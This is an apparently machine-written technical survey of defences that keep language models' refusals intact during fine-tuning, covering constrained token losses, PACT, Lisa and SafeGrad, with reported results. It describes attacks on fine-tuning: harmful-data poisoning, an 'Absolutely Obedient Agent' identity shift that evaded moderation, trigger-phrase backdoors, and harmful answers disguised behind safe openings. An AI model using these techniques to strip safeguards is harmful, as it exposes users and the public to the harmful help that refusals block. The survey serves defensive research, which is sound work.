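# Loss functions and gradient filters that preserve safety when language models are fine-tuned

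## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and where a defence can act

Safety-preserving fine-tuning is a group of methods for training a language model on new data without weakening its refusals of harmful requests. Companies that release chat models align them by training them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Customers often train an aligned model further on their own data, to sort support tickets or write in a house style, for example. This can weaken its refusals, sometimes even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

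*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) groups several remedies as "constraint-aware loss functions to filter harmful gradients", though two of the methods it cites are not loss functions. SEAL selects training examples, and Safe LoRA edits the weights after training has ended. All the methods aim to let the model learn the customer's task while limiting how much safe behaviour it loses. They act on the customer's training run or its result and leave the earlier safety training unchanged.

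### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on pairs of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and raises the probability of that answer. The loss on one pair is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability of the answer's $t$-th token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1. The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average over the customer's examples. No term in it refers to safety, so a model can stop refusing without any increase in the loss.

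Training lowers the loss in small steps. The task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}(\theta_k).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice the training program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.

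The same step also changes safety. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be a loss that measures how far safe behaviour has been lost, for example the SFT loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be its gradient, the safety gradient. For a small step,

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{k+1}) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_k) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

If the dot product of the fine-tuning and safety gradients is −2 and the learning rate is 0.1, one gradient step raises the safety loss by about 0.2. A negative dot product is called a gradient conflict, which SafeGrad measures and corrects at each step.

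Many customers and researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of training all the weights. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The weight update, which is the difference between the layer's weights after and before fine-tuning, is exactly $sBA$, so it is easy to inspect or edit.

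### The discovery of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps and reached 80.3% with 50 examples.

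Screening the data for harmful text would not have stopped a variant of the attack, which used ten examples with no toxic content to teach the model a new identity, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". After ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools tested had flagged the data. Ordinary data also did damage, though less. One pass over Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. The similar Alpaca set also weakened both models' safety. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

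Qi and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, mixing refusals into the training data. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still more than ten times the original 1.8%.

### What later work adds on the cause

The leading explanation for why harmless data damages safety was gradient conflict, in which a few unusual examples push the weights against safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 harmless examples with the least conflict. For a version of the model with extra safety training, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Across six such comparisons, using two ranking methods, the low-conflict set did less damage than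 the random set in five and more in one. Conflict therefore affects how much safety the model loses, but a defence that only deletes the most conflicting examples will not prevent the loss.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disturbs the late layers that turn recognition into refusal. In one test, they copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the start of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which the model favoured refusal over compliance. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next-token probabilities, so copying it would restore most of the margin wherever the damage arose. The recovery experiments are more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%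 after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that had lost the underlying knowledge would be unlikely to relearn it so quickly.

In the same study, LoRA slowed the weakening of refusals but did not prevent it. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the standard Llama-3.1 model's attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while LoRA lowered it to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 71.2% after full fine-tuning and 44.8% after LoRA. However, full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so some of the increase in attack success may reflect general damage that less aggressive training would avoid.

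*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on ten synthetic harmful examples and tracked the internal directions associated with refusal. Harmful prompts activated those directions progressively less during training, and the paper concludes that generic forgetting alone does not explain this decline. The result appears to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal survives, but they trained on harmless data, and harmful data may well break refusals differently.

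*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why harmless training might weaken safety. It supposes that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in weight space and that the task gradient does not point along them at first. Because the task loss is curved, the gradient can bend towards these directions as the weights move. Under these assumptions, the weights' drift along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending. The safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so it scales as $t^4$ in early training, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

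They infer that all existing defences miss this effect because they use only first-order slopes. The inference is too strong for defences that recompute the safety gradient at every step. Once the weights have drifted, the safety loss has a slope again, and the next correction can respond to it. The argument applies more strongly to methods that fix the safe directions in advance.

Hsiung and colleagues study an earlier stage, the data used in the original safety training. They aligned versions of Llama-2-7B on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data later used for fine-tuning. Similar examples produced more fragile refusals, with attack success rates up to 10.33% higher. A provider could use this finding to choose which model to offer for a given task, but it does not help once the customer has started fine-tuning.

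### The provider's position

Most of the research assumes fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains an aligned model on it, and the customer uses the result through the provider's interface without access to the weights. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a share $p$ of the upload is harmful and that the provider cannot tell which examples those are. The provider also has a safety dataset of harmful prompts with safe answers, and a second dataset of harmful prompts with harmful answers. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety evaluation that the model must pass before the customer receives it.

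Who controls the training run matters most, because someone who downloads open weights can leave the defence out. These methods therefore protect against careless users of open models but not malicious ones. On a fine-tuning service, where the provider runs the training, they protect against both careless and malicious customers.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and will accept no new jobs from remaining customers from January 6, 2027. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* recommends fine-tuning on the company's Foundry platform. According to Microsoft's documentation from March 2025, its service rejects training data with harmful content above a set severity and tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

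### Measures and test tasks

Researchers imitate a malicious upload by mixing harmful examples into the training data for a harmless task. The poison ratio is the share of examples that are harmful, so a ratio of 0.1 in a set of 1,000 means 100 harmful examples. After training, they measure the model's safety and usefulness.

The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model flags as unsafe, so lower is better. For example, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, collect answers to 700 prompts and count an answer as harmful if the classifier assigns any category of harm a probability above 0.4. Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, but definitions vary. Guo and colleagues count the answers that a GPT-4o mini judge labels unsafe.

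These numbers can be compared within a paper but rarely between papers. For example, before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a harmful score of 55.3% in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments and an attack success rate of 6.2% in those of Guo and colleagues, which use different prompts and judges.

Task accuracy is the fine-tuned model's score on held-out examples of the customer's task. Three public datasets usually stand in for that task:

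- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- AG News asks which of four topics a news item belongs to.
- GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems in words.

The choice of task affects what an experiment can show. Qwen-3.5-4B, one of the models that Entesari and Fazlyab use, gets 91.5% on SST-2 and 28.0% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. If a defence prevents the model from learning, the model can therefore still score well on sentiment but poorly on arithmetic.

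The harmful material mostly comes from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. Entesari and Fazlyab use 5,000 of its safe pairs as their safety dataset, its unsafe pairs as the poison, and a separate part of it for their test prompts. The defence therefore uses data covering the same kinds of harm as the test.

### Safe fine-tuning as a constrained problem

The common aim has a compact form. If $\theta_0$ denotes the weights of the aligned model, the provider wants to

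$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_0) \le \varepsilon.$$

The goal is to minimise task loss while keeping the drop in safety within a limit $\varepsilon$. Many methods replace the limit with a penalty and minimise $L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to safety.

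A model with a single weight shows the difference between a penalty and a hard constraint. Suppose the aligned model sits at $\theta = 0$, the safety loss is $\theta^2$ and the task loss is $(\theta - a)^2$, where $a$ is the weight that best fits the customer's data. The limit on safety loss is 1. With a penalty of $\lambda = 2$, training minimises $(\theta - a)^2 + 2\theta^2$ and settles at $\theta = a/3$. If $a = 3$, this gives $\theta = 1$, exactly on the limit. If $a = 6$, the same penalty gives $\theta = 2$, where the safety loss is 4, while the hard constraint keeps the weight at 1. If $a = 0.6$, the penalty gives $\theta = 0.2$, which raises the task loss even though 0.6 is already within the limit, while the constraint leaves the weight at 0.6. A penalty therefore has to be tuned to data that the provider has not seen.

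When a hard constraint limits the safety loss, the training program estimates that loss from small random batches. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that noise in these estimates can push the model over the limit, so they suggest a safety margin. The limit also covers only what the safety dataset measures.

The penalty in *Surgery* shows how indirect the safety term can be. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, units called attention heads decide how much each token draws on the others, and many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, often the first. Liu and colleagues found that some heads do this more on harmful answers than on refusals, and that more heads do so as the poison ratio grows. Their loss is

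$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h),$$

where $H$ is the set of heads and $d_h$ is head $h$'s average attention to that token on harmful answers minus the same average on refusals. Heads with a negative difference add nothing. The method lowered the harmful score by 5.46 percentage points on average against Lisa, an earlier defence that alternates between task training and safety training.

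### Four places for the limit to act

A formula for the whole training run shows where a defence can intervene. With plain gradient steps and batches of $B$ examples,

$$\theta_K - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{k} \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \nabla \ell_{i,t}(\theta_k),$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of example $i$. The total weight update is a sum over steps, each step a sum over examples, and each example a sum over tokens. To a first approximation the harm to safety adds up in the same way, so a defence can try to remove it at any of these levels.

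| Where the limit acts | What the defence changes | Methods | Loss function in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss | How far training can shift the probabilities of particular answer tokens | Constrained fine-tuning of an answer's first tokens | Yes |
| Training example | Which examples remain, or how much each counts | SEAL, GradShield, Antibody | No |
| Gradient step | The direction of each step | SafeGrad, the chance constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab | No: a separate rule corrects the gradient |
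| Weight update | The difference from the aligned weights | Safe LoRA, AsFT, CWAC | Only where the restriction is a penalty in the loss, as in AsFT |

The penalty in *Surgery* is also a loss function in the strict sense. A gradient filter needs a loss to compute the safety gradient, but the resulting update direction may not be the gradient of any single fixed loss.

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA have similar names but act at different stages. After training, Safe LoRA projects the LoRA update of selected layers onto directions associated with alignment, and it needs no training data. SaLoRA computes a safety direction from the safety dataset before training and removes that direction from the gradient at every step. At a poison ratio of 0.5 on SST-2, Entesari and Fazlyab measured harmful scores for Qwen-3.5-4B of 36.3% with Safe LoRA, 54.0% with SaLoRA and 54.6% with no defence.

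## Constrained fine-tuning of an answer's first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A defence therefore doesn't have to restrain every token, which would let the model learn little from the customer's data. They designed a loss that keeps the model's predictions for the first few tokens close to the aligned model's and leaves the rest almost free.

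### The evidence for the first tokens

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much safety depends on such openings, Qi and colleagues made the base model, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for this model, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma-7B. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by teaching little more than the opening.

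In the opposite test, the researchers forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. It went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given 40.

They also compared the aligned and base models at each position of a harmful answer, using the KL divergence. For two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

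where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions match. If the aligned model gives a refusal token 0.96 and "Sure" 0.04, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.39. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs it was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

When an aligned model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first tokens, where the aligned model gives the training answers little probability. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six.

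Fine-tuning on harmless data showed a similar pattern. Aligned models tend to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a task dataset often start directly with the content, so the early gradients are again large. Ten steps on Samsum, a set of chat dialogues with summaries, raised the attack success rate to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large early steps disturb the model's refusal openings as well as its friendly ones.

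Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose an explanation for why safety training concentrates on an answer's first tokens. The size of the gradient on the correct next token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.01 and a later word has 0.95, their gradients are proportional to 0.99 and 0.05. They prove that late tokens barely change if the base model is almost certain of them. However, their measurements show probabilities nearer 0.5, at which the gradient would still be about half its maximum. The proof therefore explains a bias towards early tokens better than complete concentration on them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to gradients that decay along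 the answer.

### The loss and its gradient

For each answer token, the constrained loss compares the current model with a frozen copy of the aligned one. Let

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This is zero when training starts and grows as the token becomes more probable. The loss on one example is

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t r_t), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

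where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$.

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$. The chain rule brings out a factor $\beta_t$, which cancels the one in $2/\beta_t$. Because the aligned model is frozen, the gradient of $r_t$ is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$. The gradient for one token is therefore

$$-2\,\sigma(-\beta_t r_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

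Plain SFT has the gradient $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the new loss multiplies it by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}}{\pi_\theta}\right) = \frac{2}{1+(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}.$$

A token's weight is 1 when fine-tuning starts. It falls towards 0 as the token becomes more probable than in the aligned model, and rises towards 2 as the token becomes less probable.

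| Token's probability relative to the aligned model | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Suppose the aligned model begins its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts, and fine-tuning raises this to once in 100. The model still almost always refuses, but a β of 2 has already cut the gradient for that token to 2% of its ordinary size. With a β of 0.1, 89% of the gradient remains.

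The weight is never negative, so the loss can slow a rise in a token's probability but cannot reverse it. Qi and colleagues prove that for very large β the loss reaches its minimum only where the two models match, if every possible token occurs in the data at each position. Real datasets do not meet this condition. If every training answer opens with the same word, training can raise that word's probability without penalty, and updates from later tokens can also raise it because all positions share the same parameters. Refusal words do not appear in harmful training answers, so the loss protects them only by limiting how much probability other words can gain.

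### Settings and results

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Because every weight starts at 1, the first steps are the same as in plain SFT and could break the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. They therefore raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (warm-up).

They tested three attacks from the 2023 study. The first used 100 harmful examples, and the second used the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" identity with 100 examples instead of ten. The third, backdoor poisoning, mixed 100 refusals with 100 harmful answers whose prompts contained a secret trigger phrase, so that the model would appear safe until someone used the phrase. The harmless tasks were Samsum, SQL Create Context, which turns questions into database queries, and GSM8K. The score for Samsum and SQL Create Context measures word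 overlap with a reference answer.

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, include plain SFT with the same warm-up:

| Fine-tuning data and measure | Before | Plain SFT | Plain SFT, warm-up | Constrained loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples: attack success | 1.5 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting: attack success | 0 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger: attack success | 1.7 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 10.9 |
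| Samsum: attack success | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Samsum: task score | 25.5 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| SQL: attack success | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| SQL: task score | 14.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K: attack success | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K: task accuracy | 25.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 37.4 |

Against the attacks, the constrained loss provides most of the protection but still needs the warm-up. Without the warm-up, attack success under the constrained loss was 29.1% for harmful examples and 69.6% for identity shifting. On the harmless tasks, the warm-up alone gave nearly all the protection. On Samsum, the constrained loss without warm-up left attack success at 23.1%, almost the same as plain SFT. A provider worried only about careless customers could therefore get most of the benefit from the warm-up alone, without lowering task scores.

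On Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the constrained loss reduced attack success after training on harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. GSM8K accuracy was 63.6% with the constrained loss and 63.3% with plain SFT.

A further experiment supports concentrating the constraint on the early tokens. With β at 0.1 for every token, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2 to 86.2%. With β at 2 for every token, the rate was 0.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning.

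Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen the safety training itself by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. With five harmful tokens forced at the start of an answer, attack success fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Plain SFT on the 100 harmful examples still raised attack success to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% when the original model was fine-tuned the same way. Shallow safety training therefore seems to be only part of the reason fine-tuning breaks refusals, although the model was given a short extra round of this training rather than being aligned that way from the start.

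### PACT: choosing tokens by their role

Constraining five fixed positions assumes that the words that matter for safety appear there. PACT, introduced by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identifies the words themselves. The aligned model responds to harmful questions. At every position in those responses, the researchers subtract the base model's probability for each vocabulary token from the aligned model's. They average the differences and keep the 50 tokens with the highest averages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant".

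Wang and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by changing the tokens' scores while the Qwen base model answered harmful prompts. Boosting the tokens cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it only to 41.5%. When random tokens were boosted instead, the rate was 35.0%. Boosting the tokens is clearly enough to produce refusals, but the modest effect of blocking them is weaker evidence that the model depends on them.

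The most obvious way to preserve these probabilities is a single KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues reject it for two reasons. A weak penalty lets the safety tokens lose probability, while a strong one holds every token in place and stops the model from learning the task. PACT therefore restricts the penalty to the safety tokens and weights them by their scores $d(v)$. Its target distribution is

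$$\tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}, \qquad v \in S,$$

where $S$ is the set of safety tokens and $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the aligned model. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\tilde p_{\text{ref},t}\,\|\,\tilde p_{\theta,t}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of answer tokens, $\tilde p_{\theta,t}$ is the current model's distribution over the same tokens without the extra weights, and λ is 3 in the main experiments.

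The weighting widens the gaps between the aligned model's probabilities for safety tokens. If two safety tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and scores of 0.3 and 0.1, their target shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the ratio between them rises from three to one to nine to one. The penalty is therefore above zero before training begins, and it pushes the model toward wider gaps than it started with. This may help explain why some PACT models end up safer than the originals.

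When a training example contains a harmful answer, the aligned model becomes less likely to refuse partway through it, as the forced-opening tests showed. This makes the model a poor reference where the penalty is needed. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the aligned model makes from the preceding answer tokens without the user's prompt. A gate sets the mixture according to how widely the two models spread their probability over the safety tokens. The gate's value always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so at early positions the predictions made without the prompt make up at least a quarter of the mixture, even on harmless data. Their share then shrinks as the answer continues.

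Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful, and compared PACT with the constrained loss. Each cell gives task accuracy, then attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, in per cent:

| Model and task | Plain SFT | Constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.7 / 94.5 | 56.0 / 80.0 | 80.9 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 |
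| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 89.9 / 95.0 | 89.3 / 45.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.6 / 87.0 | 77.6 / 78.5 | 75.8 / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 75.7 / 86.0 | 78.6 / 42.5 | 79.8 / 14.5 |

PACT was safer in every row, but after fine-tuning on GSM8K with PACT, the Qwen model still answered 29.5% of the harmful requests, up from 7.0% before fine-tuning. The constrained loss did far worse here than in the original paper. Wang and colleagues list no warm-up in their training settings, which may explain part of the gap.

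The component tests on AG News give only limited support to the idea behind PACT. With a penalty over the full vocabulary, HarmBench attack success was 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced this to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the prompt reduced it to 10.5%, by far the largest reduction. The full-vocabulary penalty also did not reduce accuracy, which was 89.3%, compared with 89.1% for the complete method. The collapse on GSM8K under a uniform β of 2 is better evidence that constraining every token can block learning.

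PACT also took 1.6 times as long as plain SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B and used 34.0 GB of memory instead of 18.7 GB. PACT needs a matching base model to identify the safety tokens, whereas the constrained loss needs only the aligned model and the customer's data.

### Harmless openings and late harm

The constrained loss does not measure harm. It slows any change from the way the aligned model would have opened an answer, whether the new opening is an equation in a math solution or "Sure" in a harmful answer. The effect on task accuracy varies widely between models. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B finished at 56.0% on GSM8K, slightly below its 56.6% before fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better than with plain SFT.

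*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports a worse outcome for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with 5% harmful data. With the constrained loss, the model reached 12.4% accuracy and answered 3.0% of the harmful test prompts safely, compared with 33.0% and 5.2% after plain SFT. The paper lists β for the first token as 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the test may not match the original method exactly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on purely harmful data, 86.7% of answers were safe with the constrained loss, compared with 12.7% after plain SFT. The original result therefore holds up fairly well on the original model, but the β values may need tuning for each new model.

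A more basic weakness is that the constrained loss does little against harm that begins later in an answer. If a harmful training answer starts with a safe-sounding sentence, its first five tokens already resemble the aligned model's own, and the harmful part falls where β is only 0.1 and most of the gradient remains. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested training answers of this kind. Models trained with the constrained loss answered 5.8% of harmful prompts safely, compared with 4.6% for plain SFT, so the defence had almost no effect.

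Lyu and colleagues showed that a safe opening does not guarantee a safe continuation. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra refusal training, then inserted a harmful 25-token passage into the middle of its refusals. The model continued harmfully in 76.6% of cases.

A loss can respond to harm late in an answer if it has some signal of where the harm is. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* proposes an alternative that runs a separate safety classifier on the partial answer every five tokens. The loss is close to ordinary SFT where the classifier gives a high probability of safety, and shifts to a KL penalty towards the aligned model where that probability is low. In the test with safe-sounding openings, 78.2% of answers were safe. However, the classifier's accuracy limits the method, and the provider has to run the classifier over the whole dataset.

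PACT has no classifier, but its penalty covers every position of the answer. Wang and colleagues put a fixed refusal sentence in front of persuasive jailbreak material in the training data. With PACT, HarmBench attack success was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% without the sentence and 95.0% for plain SFT. They ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with AG News, where PACT already did very well, so it is weak evidence of how PACT would do in harder cases such as Qwen on GSM8K.

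How well the five-token rule works also depends on how the model was aligned. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes safety training that works through a model's written reasoning, and finds that divergence from the base model stays high well beyond the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer. The divergence between the model before and after safety training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the token that records the decision. Constraining the first five tokens of such a model's output would cover the start of its reasoning but miss the decision to refuse.

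## SafeGrad, which removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety

Constraining an answer's first tokens slows every change in how the model begins its answers, including harmless ones. SafeGrad instead compares each training step with a safety gradient and removes only the part of the step that would raise the safety loss. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) designed SafeGrad after finding that two simpler defences fail when a customer uploads many harmful examples.

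### SafeInstr and Lisa under heavier poisoning

SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, most of them refusals. Adding about 3% safety examples made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" The training data contained no examples planted to undermine safety, so this was an easier setting than an attack on a fine-tuning service.

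Lisa keeps the two kinds of data apart. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between a phase of training on the safety dataset and a phase on the customer's data. Safety steps cost computing time, but short safety phases gave little protection. With a poison ratio of 10% on SST-2, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 51.6% after plain SFT, 46.0% when each phase lasted 500 steps, and 48.4% with 100 safety steps for every 900 task steps. Huang and colleagues suspected that the weights drifted too far during the long task phases. They therefore added a distance penalty to the loss in both phases. In the task phase, Lisa minimises

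$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ stands for the weights at the end of the last safety phase and $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull towards them.

Across poison ratios from 0 to 30%, Lisa had an average harmful score of 39.6%, compared with 48.3% for plain SFT, and its accuracy was half a point lower. When Huang and colleagues kept the distance penalty but dropped the safety phases, the average harmful score fell further, to 32.5%, but accuracy also fell, to 87.0%. Much of Lisa's protection therefore seems to come from keeping the model near its aligned starting point. In the full method, the reference weights move after every phase, so harmful data can gradually pull them away from that point.

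Yi and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an aligned Google model, with 1,000 customer examples and 100 safety examples. The harmful scores after training on SST-2, in per cent, were:

| Poison ratio | Plain SFT | SafeInstr | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
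| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 4.2 |

The growing number of harmful examples partly explains SafeInstr's decline. At a poison ratio of 5%, there are 50 harmful examples to 100 safety examples, but at 25% there are 250 harmful ones.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline of both methods to gradient conflict. They measure it with the cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The cosine was 0.02 for purely harmless data and fell to −0.05 at a poison ratio of 25%, −0.09 at 50%, −0.13 at 75% and −0.16 for purely harmful data. This fits the counting explanation, because the task gradient is an average over the customer's examples, and each additional harmful example turns it further away from the safety gradient.

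### The conflict test and the projection

At each step, SafeGrad draws one batch from the customer's data and another from the safety dataset, and computes a gradient for each. If their dot product is zero or positive, the task gradient stays as it is. If the dot product is negative, SafeGrad replaces the task gradient with

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

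This is a projection: it removes the component that opposes the safety gradient and leaves the rest, which is at right angles to it. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient itself and takes the step

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,(g'_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 by default.

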